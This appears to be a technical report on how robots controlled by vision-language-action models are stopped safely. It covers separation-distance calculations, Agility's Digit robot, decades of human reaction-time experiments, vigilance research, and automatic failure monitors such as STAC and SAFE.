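A stop function can fail too, for example when a relay's contacts weld together and keep the motors powered. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e by the average hourly probability of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. At level d, that probability is at least one in ten million and less than one in a million. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default for an industrial robot's safety functions, together with a design in which no single fault disables the stop.

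A million hours is 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would run for 3.65 million hours a year. If each robot's stop function only just met level d, the fleet could expect three or four dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure does harm only if someone needs the stop before a technician finds the fault.

Engineers calculate the failure rate from each component's failure data, the amount of duplication, and the share of faults that the system's self-tests will catch, so the rate describes hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software can contain errors from the first day, which the standard addresses with rules on how people write and check it. The failure rate for level d doesn't include mistakes such as a neural network failing to recognise a crouching person, which can happen even when the hardware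 is working perfectly.

### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop helps only if the robot is still by the time the person reaches it. Engineers therefore calculate a protective separation distance, the smallest gap that may exist between a person and a moving robot. If the gap gets any smaller, the robot has to stop. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with people:

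Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + ξ

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop.

- Sh is how far the person walks during detection and stopping: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m.
- Sr is how far the robot travels during detection, before it starts to brake: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m.
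- Ss is how far the robot travels while braking, here 0.2 m.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is an allowance for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Here it is 0.2 m.

The total is 1.3 metres, and more than half of it is the distance the person walks. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the same speed (63 inches per second) that OSHA assumes for a hand at a power press. Someone who runs, or trips and falls towards the arm, will cover more ground than the formula allows for.

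The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second before braking begins adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed between them. If a colleague with a stop button replaced the sensor and took one second to notice the danger and press the button, that distance would grow from 1.3 to 3.64 metres, which few packing stations have room for.

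### What speed and load do to the stop

Robot makers publish stopping data so that buyers can fill in the formula. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* describes tests at 33, 66 and 100% of full speed, with several loads up to the maximum and the arm extended to different lengths. The stop signal comes when the joint is moving fastest. The graphs show results for the arm length that gave the longest stop, with stopping distance in degrees of rotation. For an arm extended 0.8 metres, ten degrees of rotation at the base moves the gripper about 14 centimetres.

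If the brakes always slow the arm at the same rate, its stopping time is proportional to its speed and its stopping distance to the square of its speed. At 66% of full speed, the arm needs a little under half the distance it needs at full speed, and at 33% about a ninth. A heavier load increases both stopping time and distance because the same motors and brakes have more mass to slow down. Doubling the load doesn't usually double the stopping distance, because the arm also has mass.

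The table applies this to the example above:

| Situation | Stopping time | Robot's stopping distance | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| Half the speed | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.78 m |
| Original speed, with a load that halves the braking rate | 0.8 s | 0.40 m | 2.14 m |

Halving the arm's speed reduces its stopping distance by 75%, but reduces the separation distance by only 40%, because the person is still walking.

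A VLA makes the second half of the table's problem, load, harder to solve. An engineer who programs an arm to move one kind of gearbox knows the gearbox's weight and the speed of every movement. A VLA chooses its movements as it goes and may pick up an item that nobody has weighed, so the engineer has to assume the heaviest load and the highest speed that the safety controller permits. A cell designed that way will often stop when it doesn't need to.

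Scalera and colleagues measured how much such caution slows the work. They had 27 volunteers walk along set paths in and out of the workspace of a Franka Emika arm, and compared three ways of choosing the stopping time in the formula. The simplest always used the worst-case time. The second checked a list of possible times and used the shortest one the motors could achieve from the arm's current position and speed, which improved total task time by 53.0%. The third calculated the shortest achievable time directly and improved total task time by 60.7%.

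The camera software that tracked people was the slowest part of the system. It limited the controller to 20 checks a second, although the arm reported its state 1,000 times a second. The calculation also assumed that the arm's dynamics were known, which would not be true if the gripper held an item of unknown weight. The experiment is good evidence that smarter stopping saves time, but it ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and a factory would need hardware with a known failure rate before relying on the method to protect people.

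### Digit, a robot that can fall over

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes several successive designs for stopping Digit, the company's two-legged robot that carries bins in factories and warehouses.

By the third generation of Agility's Digit robot, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop, so protection depended on the attention of whoever held the button. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the robot failed, Digit fell over, which Agility acknowledges created new risks. Cutting the power when the link breaks is normally the cautious choice for an arm, but a robot that needs power to stand will fall if a radio fault triggers the same rule.

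Agility next moved the safety controller on board, where it can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which works on command and when the robot loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot has stopped gently, without falling. Customers' staff got a handheld control they could use to intervene. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists new features including an emergency stop button, safety functions at performance level d, and a network protocol for safety messages. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that this network carries emergency stop signals and sensor feedback.

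Agility decided that this still didn't guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers. The mechanics support that decision. If an arm doesn't slow down properly during a category 1 stop, the safety controller can fall back on category 0 and cut the power. A walking robot has no such fallback, and its controlled stop depends on the leg motors, battery and balance software, one of which may be what has failed. The separation formula doesn't cover a fall either, because it assumes the robot stops moving when braking ends. A robot 1.8 metres tall that topples forward can hit someone 1.8 metres away, half a metre beyond the safe distance in the example.

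For a robot that has to balance, sitting or kneeling is the most dependable safe state because it can stay there without power. Standing still is quicker and blocks the aisle for less time, but it is safe only while everything that keeps the robot balanced keeps working. A robot on a ramp or halfway through a doorway may have to walk somewhere else before it sits or kneels.

### Digit 5 and what its maker has yet to prove

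In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It weighs 129 kilograms and can carry 22.7 kilograms. According to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report, it has three new safety functions. AI algorithms and several types of sensor watch for people, lights and sounds announce the robot's movements, and a separate safety controller starts a graded response when someone enters the danger area. Digit 5 can avoid the person, stop or sit down. In Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), Agility's chief technology officer says that the choice depends on the sort of human presence the robot detects.

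Of these responses, only sitting leaves the robot safe without power, but it takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking towards the robot would cover 3.2 metres in that time. Tangermann describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Corners are where a robot's own sensors give the least warning.

Agility's partnership with FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, may help with corners. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors, and a pendant that a person can use to stop it. The pendant lets a supervisor stop the robot from a distance, but they still have to notice the problem first.

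Keeping a set distance is also awkward for a machine whose job is to handle things. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, points out that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. The detector therefore has to tell a person's hand from the bin beside it.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive claims of this problem that "we have solved it", but customers can't yet buy the robot in question. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales late that year. Ynetnews' *Nvidia unveils end-to-end safety system for robotics and physical AI* reported that Agility would have its safety software and AI components assessed against ISO 13849 and other standards "before final third-party certification". NVIDIA runs the inspection programme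 that carries out this assessment, and also supplies the computer for Digit's human detection. According to NVIDIA, an American accreditation body has approved the programme as competent and impartial, but a supplier's inspection is still a weaker guarantee than a certificate from an independent body.

Agility's fleet has not run long enough to show whether its stop function meets performance level d, which requires less than one failure in a million hours. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if their stop function had never failed in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 22,000 hours. Those robots also worked behind barriers, so the hours provide almost no evidence of how reliably Digit 5 will detect a person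 in an open aisle. Neither Claims Journal nor 凤凰网 gives a rate of missed detections or the time the robot takes to sit down, and a buyer would need both to calculate a separation distance.

### Held loads and lost connections

A robot may drop what it is holding when it stops, depending on its gripper. A suction gripper may drop a box when its pump loses power, unless a valve keeps the vacuum in. A gripper held closed by springs will keep its grip. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not make the machine drop or throw a piece it is holding.

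If an arm has pinned someone against a rack, a stop that clamps the brakes will keep them pinned. Robot makers therefore provide a way to move the joints without power, typically by releasing the brakes by hand. Releasing the brake on a joint that carries weight can let the arm drop, so the people nearby need to have practised releasing the brakes.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and that engineers should approve in advance how each action will end if it is interrupted. For a robot halfway through lifting a tote onto a high shelf, the best option may be to finish the lift. Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing this by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points in its task and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Random testing suits a VLA well because nobody can list in advance every position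 in which it might be stopped. This approach applies to an orderly withdrawal of authorisation, but the emergency stop must still work at once if, for example, the shelf is about to fall on someone.

Silence from a wireless stop button could mean that all is well or that the link has failed. The pendant therefore usually sends a short message many times a second, and the robot stops if the messages cease for longer than a set time. If that time is too short, every patch of poor reception in the warehouse will halt the robot, and staff will lose patience with it. If it is half a second, the robot could keep moving for half a second after someone presses the button, should the link have just failed. At the speeds in the earlier example, that adds another 1.3 metres to the separation distance.

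Losing the connection to a VLA that runs in the cloud is less serious if the safety controller is on the robot. The arm finishes its current chunk of movements and can then wait in a category 2 stop. The warehouse loses production, perhaps from every robot at once, but the safety controller still protects people.

### Who may restart the robot

Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the robot, only make a restart possible. A person must then start it deliberately, using a control meant for that purpose. That person must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there.

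The regulation also lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. An arm can therefore resume after a protective stop once the packer has stepped back. Automatic restart is reasonable if the sensors cover the whole area. A light curtain at the entrance detects a technician walking in, but not one already inside and kneeling behind a pallet. In a cell like that, someone should have to look inside and press a reset button outside the fence before the robot restarts. A walking robot needs the same care before it stands up, because a 129-kilogram machine rising from the floor is itself a hazard.

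After a stop, a VLA robot's software should also discard the unfinished action chunk and take new images before anything moves. If the arm resumed the old chunk, it would follow a plan based on an image from before the stop, and someone may since have cleared the spilled items from the cell. The policy should have no way to reset the safety controller.

These rules cover whether people are clear of the machine, not whether anyone understands why it went wrong. If the scene has barely changed, the same model may repeat its mistake after a restart. A sensible site would let anyone stop a robot but let fewer people restart it after an emergency stop, and would expect them to find the cause first. However, a packer who knows that every press of the button means waiting half an hour for a technician will press it less often. A site could reduce this reluctance by making the restart quick when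 the stop turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Wrong actions that stay within the limits

A safety controller acts on measurements such as speed, position, force and the distance to the nearest person. If a VLA places a bottle of drain cleaner in a customer's grocery order, gently and at a permitted speed, every measurement stays within range and the controller doesn't stop the arm. Gill-Lakhowal similarly notes that a physically safe action can still be unauthorised.

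Engineers can add limits for the mistakes they foresee, such as keeping the gripper away from the shelf where the chemicals are. But companies buy VLAs to handle items and tasks that nobody has listed in advance, so engineers cannot list every possible mistake either. The calculations do establish that the robot will stop within a known time and distance once a stop signal arrives, as long as the load is within the tested range and the brakes are in good order. The arm holding the drain cleaner could stop in 0.4 seconds, but a person or software would first have to notice which bottle it was.

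## Experiments on how quickly people notice a fault and stop a robot

A person's share of intervention latency is the time they take to notice that a robot is moving wrongly, decide to stop it and reach the button. Researchers have measured this by making an arm move wrongly beside a person and timing the response. Most of these experiments date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when robots mainly injured technicians. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that in 27 of 36 robot-related injuries in Sweden, the injured person was adjusting, repairing or programming the machine. The researchers wanted to know how slowly an arm should move near technicians, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a packer beside a VLA arm.

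### An arm that went the wrong way

One of these experiments, published in Japan by Sugimoto and colleagues in 1984, helped to set a speed limit. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes it in some detail. Seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged" used a teach pendant, the handheld control that technicians use to program a robot arm. Each held down a button to make the arm rise, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They had to release the button to stop it.

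On average, participants released the button 0.53 seconds after the arm first moved. Adding two standard deviations gives 1.42 seconds, and an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels about 20 centimetres in that time. A technician's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm during programming, so at that speed the arm should stop just short of it. Japanese guidance adopted 14 centimetres per second as the speed an arm should switch to when someone starts teaching it.

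The 1.42 seconds is not a worst case. The standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. A bell curve would put about 12% of responses before the arm moved, so a few very slow responses must have stretched the distribution. The usual rule that only about 2% of cases lie more than two standard deviations above the mean therefore doesn't apply. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, one can be sure only that at most a fifth of responses took longer than 1.42 seconds.

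The participants' task was also easy, because they were already watching the arm with a finger on the control. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes the response as pressing a stop button, but in the longer report participants let go of the control, which requires no reaching.

### Perceiving, deciding and pressing

Helander and Karwan wanted a model that could predict such times for other robots and other workplaces. They divided the person's response into three parts:

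T = Tp + Td + Tm

A person needs time to perceive the arm's movement (Tp), decide (Td), and move a hand to the stop button (Tm). If the arm is a distance d away and approaches at speed v, it reaches the person in d/v seconds. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) adds the time the controller and brakes take, which must also fit within d/v.

In the model, perception takes perhaps 50 milliseconds when the arm's movement is obvious and 300 milliseconds when it is barely noticeable. How noticeable the movement is depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background, and what else the person is doing. The model doesn't cover people with their backs to the arm, because they can't be expected to see it move.

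For the hand movement, the model uses a version of Fitts's law, which relates the time to hit a target to its distance D and its size S:

Tm = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

The constant I is typically 70 to 120 milliseconds. With I at 100 milliseconds, reaching a four-centimetre button 60 centimetres away takes about 0.4 seconds. Doubling the distance adds only 0.1 seconds if the person can still reach the button without moving from where they are. Having to walk two metres to it first adds more than a second.

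Conditions in real workplaces can be worse. The lead researcher spent six days observing arc-welding robots at a factory, where operators stood close to the arm about 30 times a day to clean the welding tip. According to the report's task analysis, they couldn't reach the emergency stop while cleaning.

The model also accounts for a person who responds in time but makes the wrong choice, an error that measuring response times does not capture. Its total risk is the probability of responding too late plus the probability of seeing a dangerous movement and judging it safe.

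### Speed, light and the size of the button

Helander and colleagues tested part of the model on nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, an arm moved back and forth between a starting point and a target 20 to 30 times, and on three of those movements it went past the target. The men had to hit a palm-sized button when it did. At 15 centimetres per second they took about 0.40 seconds, and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second they took only about 0.25 seconds, because a fast overrun is easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres. The faster arm was therefore more dangerous, though tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun.

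*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* describes a similar test with another nine men, aged 20 to 30, and a General Electric P-50 arm. It counts failures to respond separately from slow responses. This matters because an average response time leaves out people who did not respond.

*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) used conditions more like those of a real job. Five students and four industrial workers watched for unexpected movements while doing another task. The robot's arm travelled further before they stopped it when the task was more demanding, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was as dim as 10 lux. Raising the light level above 100 lux made no further difference. Beauchamp recommended that robots without a hold-to-run switch move no faster than 17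 centimetres per second when people are nearby, instead of the American standard's 25, which Helander and colleagues had already called "clearly arbitrary".

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the hand movement. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 rested three fingers on a touch pad. When the P-50 robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers, which started the timer, and pressed a stop button in one of ten positions on the pendant. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. A button on the front of the pendant was quickest to reach, and a one-inch button was about 7% quicker to press than a half-inch one. Good button placement is worthwhile, but it saves a few hundredths of a second, and a distracted person can lose far more than that before their hand starts to move.

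### Older and younger workers

*Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993), a Japanese study, compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. Participants held a stop button and waited for a medium-sized industrial arm to start without warning. When they only had to watch the arm, the older group reacted in 0.26 seconds on average and the younger group in 0.24, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they also had to read numbers aloud from a screen, the averages rose to 0.38 and 0.31 seconds.

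The older group varied more. Three of its nine members were about as fast as the students, while the other six were clearly slower. Fukaya added three standard deviations to the mean to estimate a time that would cover nearly everyone. When participants kept a hand on the arm to feel it move and did mental arithmetic, this time was 0.86 seconds for the older group and 0.56 for the students. Fukaya calculated that someone standing half a metre from this arm at full speed would need to stop it within 0.5 seconds. Fukaya did not think choosing only fast workers was a good solution, because even they can't always be at their best.

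In an earlier test with a small arm, participants who could hear the arm but not see it missed 30% of its movements from 50 centimetres away and 50% from 150 centimetres. The room was about as noisy as an office. Fukaya's average response times of 0.89 and 1.11 seconds include only the trials in which someone noticed the movement. A packer facing away from an arm in a much louder warehouse cannot rely on hearing it go wrong.

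| Experiment | People | What the time includes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugimoto and colleagues | 11, mostly students | Noticing, deciding, letting go of a button | 0.53 s |
| Helander and colleagues | 9 men aged 20–60 | Noticing, deciding, pressing a nearby button | 0.25–0.40 s |
| Collins | 12 men aged 21–30 | Moving the hand only | 0.11–0.17 s |
| Fukaya, watching while reading aloud | 9 people aged 64–75 | Noticing, deciding, pressing a button already in the hand | 0.38 s |
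| Fukaya, watching while reading aloud | 4 people aged 22–24 | The same | 0.31 s |

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests recently, or at all with a VLA. Newer studies tend to measure how people feel about a robot. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), for example, 56 people worked beside a robot arm in virtual reality and reported more surprise and fear when it moved faster. Fatigue is another gap in the research. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* points out that the robot safety standards treat a worker's abilities as constant, although tiredness can change reaction time.

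### How far the robot travels

The table below shows how far an arm moves before the person responds, based on Sugimoto and colleagues' mean response time and their slower figure. It does not include braking distance.

| Speed of the arm | In 0.53 s | In 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m/s, the Japanese teaching speed | 0.07 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.25 m/s, the limit in reduced-speed manual mode | 0.13 m | 0.36 m |
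| 1.0 m/s, as in the separation example | 0.53 m | 1.42 m |
| 1.5 m/s, a fast arm in automatic mode | 0.80 m | 2.1 m |

At the manual-mode speed limit, an arm would move about 13 centimetres before a technician with an average response time triggered a stop. If it started 20 centimetres away, it would have to brake within the remaining 7 centimetres to avoid hitting the technician. A slow response would come too late, which is one reason technicians in the cell use an enabling switch.

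In the earlier separation example, replacing the sensor with a colleague who takes 1.42 seconds to press a button increases the required gap from 1.3 to 4.7 metres. A site with that much space around every arm could put up a fence instead. At the average time of 0.53 seconds, the gap would still be 2.4 metres.

People are also poor judges of how much room they need. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which participants stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. When the arm moved at 14 centimetres per second, the median distance they chose was 1.3 centimetres, which it would cover in less than a tenth of a second. In the test by Helander and colleagues, an arm moving at almost the same speed travelled 6 centimetres before anyone stopped it. Nagamachi's participants were students in a university laboratory, who may have assumed that nobody would let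 the robot hit them. But workers who have spent months beside a slow arm without an accident may well assume the same.

### Why a VLA's mistakes would take longer to catch

Participants in these experiments knew to expect faults. Collins told them that the arm was newly installed and malfunctioned often, and let them practise 20 emergency stops. In the test by Helander and colleagues, at least one movement in ten was a fault. Warehouse operators would not keep a robot that failed so often, so a packer has far less reason to expect a fault in any given minute.

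The faults were also sudden and unmistakable, because the arm either started when it should have been still or passed a point where it had always stopped. With a VLA, people often have no such expected movement to compare with what they see. A person may see the gripper veer left as quickly as a participant in the 1980s would have, but they still have to work out whether it is a mistake.

Some evidence on when people intervene comes from research that uses human corrections to train robots. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience of remote control to supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The instructions may have encouraged this pattern, since participants were supposed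 to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Waiting until progress stalls or reverses is still a reasonable way to supervise a robot that often recovers by itself, but it means that the person doesn't respond to the first wrong movement.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives a simple model of the delay before a supervisor takes over. In the model, the supervisor adds up the robot's recent errors and intervenes when the total passes a threshold. If errors accumulate at a steady rate, doubling the threshold doubles the delay. Distraction and trust in a policy that has been improving both raise the threshold. In the paper's simulations, mostly of driving, the human supervisor sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash.

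Suppose a VLA arm has lost track of a bottle and keeps closing its gripper on air. Each attempt takes four seconds, and the packer knows that two misses are normal. If they press stop after the third, the intervention latency is over 12 seconds, and making the button easier to reach would barely shorten it. The delay hardly matters here, but it would matter a great deal if each attempt pushed a glass jar nearer to the edge of the shelf.

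The old reaction times apply better to a fault like a lunge towards someone's face. People might react even faster in real danger, since Collins's participants stood behind a plywood barrier and Fukaya found that the small arm in the first test hardly seemed dangerous. But fear can also make people step back or raise their hands instead of pressing a button.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a series of dance workshops in which people performed next to moving robot arms while a colleague held a stop button for each arm. In one recording, the colleague kept her hand over the button and followed the end of the arm with her eyes for 17 seconds, then pressed it as the arm neared the dancer's thigh. She caught the problem, but she was watching only one robot and had no other task. One participant said that even with practice, it was hard to foresee what the robot's movements might lead to.

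### When faults are rare

Helander and Karwan's model includes a reason why people miss rare faults even when they are paying full attention. It borrows from signal detection theory, which treats a supervisor as someone who has to sort ambiguous movements into safe and dangerous. They set a threshold for how alarming a movement must look before they press stop. The best threshold, β, depends on the share p of movements that are dangerous and on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

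β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a missed danger)

Suppose missing a dangerous movement is 100 times as bad as stopping the robot needlessly, and dangerous movements look on average three standard deviations more alarming than safe ones. If one movement in ten is dangerous, a supervisor who applies the formula perfectly will miss about 1% of the dangerous ones. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the same supervisor, with the same eyesight and attention, will miss 23%, because nearly all slightly odd movements are then harmless and stopping the arm for each one is no longer worthwhile.

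Inspectors adjust their threshold less than the theory recommends, so the effect on people should be smaller. But management can raise the threshold. Helander and Karwan warn that pressure to keep the line moving, or a penalty for restarting the robot, may lead operators to let dangerous movements pass.

Experiments on visual search have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

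Attention also fades with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Fukaya saw signs of a decline much sooner. Participants with nothing to do but watch the small arm responded noticeably more slowly when they had to wait over two minutes for it to move.

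A packer who oversees a robot also has another job to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. A packer working with a VLA that performs well every day most resembles the participants who had several tasks and a system of constant reliability.

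### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working. She cites Mackworth's research to argue that nobody, however motivated, can watch for unlikely faults for much more than half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect these faults, and someone still has to notice when the alarm fails.

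Another irony is that when a company uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, people can't check its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, a packer working beside a VLA-controlled robot can tell that a bottle is in the wrong tote but can't check 50 commands a second.

Bainbridge also worried that operators who take over only in emergencies, when the work is hardest, get little practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training. This concern applies more to correcting a robot than to stopping one, which takes little skill. All eight participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study had used remote control before, but about 30% of their takeovers left the task further from completion than it was when they took over.

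### What helps people stay alert

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining attention. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse at detecting signals, as people who watched without breaks did. Telling people after each signal whether they had caught it also helped. A warehouse could provide breaks from watching fairly easily by rotating people between watching robots and other work. Feedback is harder to provide because someone has to know about the faults that the supervisor missed.

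Occasionally taking active control also helps people notice faults. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, returned the monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those people were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. Busywork is less useful. Bainbridge notes that operators are often required to keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

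Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Factories have long used a similar method. Fukaya mentions that inspection lines deliberately include defective items to keep inspectors ready. Seeding faults in a robot's work could do the same for the people overseeing it.

None of these remedies has been proven in use with VLA robots. They all make people more likely to notice a fault, but do little to shorten the half second it takes to respond. They suit a supervisor watching for wrong items or stalled arms, but not someone standing within reach of a fast arm, for whom half a second is too long.

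### Experts who waited and novices who didn't

Experience with robots changes when people step in, though not always in the expected direction. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, recruited 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and 5 with substantial experience. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could help it once in each by setting a point for it to drive to. The robot's behaviour was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same mistakes until they intervened. In three of the tunnels, the robot got stuck. In the other, it kept driving but turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter one it hadn't.

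Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, usually because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover on its own. This helped, as the robot explored more of the tunnels after their interventions than after the novices' or when left alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some made things worse. Yet among the 19 of 27 people who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experts, averaging 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, while the middle group averaged 4.2.

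With only five experts, these results are suggestive at best. The statistical analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so the differences between groups are less certain than they look. Patience is useful only where waiting does little harm. An expert can safely give a tracked robot stuck in an empty tunnel another ten seconds, but an expert who has learned to wait like this with a robot arm may respond more slowly than a nervous beginner when the arm moves towards a colleague.

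In the tunnel where the robot took the wrong route, only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake, and on average the robot did better without help. The robot's movement looked normal, so a supervisor could only see the mistake by comparing its route with the map and realising that it had been there before. When a VLA arm smoothly packs the wrong bottle, the mistake is hard to notice for the same reason.

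Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Asking would have worked in the three tunnels where the robot got stuck, since software can detect that a robot has stopped moving. When it took the wrong route, the robot would have needed to detect its own mistake before it could ask.

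## Robot trials of automatic monitors that warn a person

Before a robot can alert a person that it needs help, software called a runtime monitor has to detect the need. Several times a second, the monitor computes a score from the robot's cameras, its planned movements or the internal activity of the VLA, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually count results by episode, meaning one attempt at a task. The detection rate is the share of failed episodes that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes that did. Neither rate measures whether the alarm left a person enough time to act.

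### Plans that contradict each other

A VLA usually plans more actions than it carries out before planning again, so successive action chunks overlap in time. If they keep disagreeing where they overlap, the policy may be failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called STAC that measures this disagreement. Because two single chunks can differ by chance, STAC samples many possible chunks at each step, measures how much the old and new sets differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences during the episode. Repeated changes of plan therefore produce a high total even if no single change stands out.

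The researchers tried STAC on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair. The robot ran a learned policy smaller than a VLA. STAC caught eight of the ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of the ten successful episodes. Its alarms came an average of 9.8 seconds into the episode.

They also sent the camera images to GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, with a description of the task and the time elapsed, and asked whether the robot was failing. GPT-4o caught nine of the ten failures with no false alarms, at 12.9 seconds on average. It typically took 14 seconds to reply, so the 12.9 seconds is presumably the time of the last image it received, and a person would have heard the alarm much later. Together, the two monitors caught all ten failures with one false alarm. Twenty episodes are too few to trust these rates. A monitor that raises false alarms in 20% of successful episodes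 would still raise none in ten such episodes about one time in nine.

STAC tends to miss a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model raised that to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by about seven percentage points.

Sampling many chunks also slows down a large model. *SAFE* (2025) reports that generating ten samples instead of one made one VLA, π0, about 1.5 times slower and another, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower. A version of STAC that used only one sample did no better than chance on a real arm.

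### Signals from inside the VLA

*SAFE* introduces a failure detector that uses the VLA's internal features, the thousands of numbers that its last layer produces before they become movements. When a VLA is failing, these numbers often fall into a recognisable region, even across different tasks. A small neural network learns to identify that region from episodes that people have labelled only as successes or failures. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each inference.

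The real-robot test of the failure detector SAFE used a Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. SAFE's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, was 87% on tasks it had trained on and 64% on tasks it had not. Guessing gives 50%, so SAFE was only modestly better than guessing on new tasks, which are what a warehouse buys a VLA to handle.

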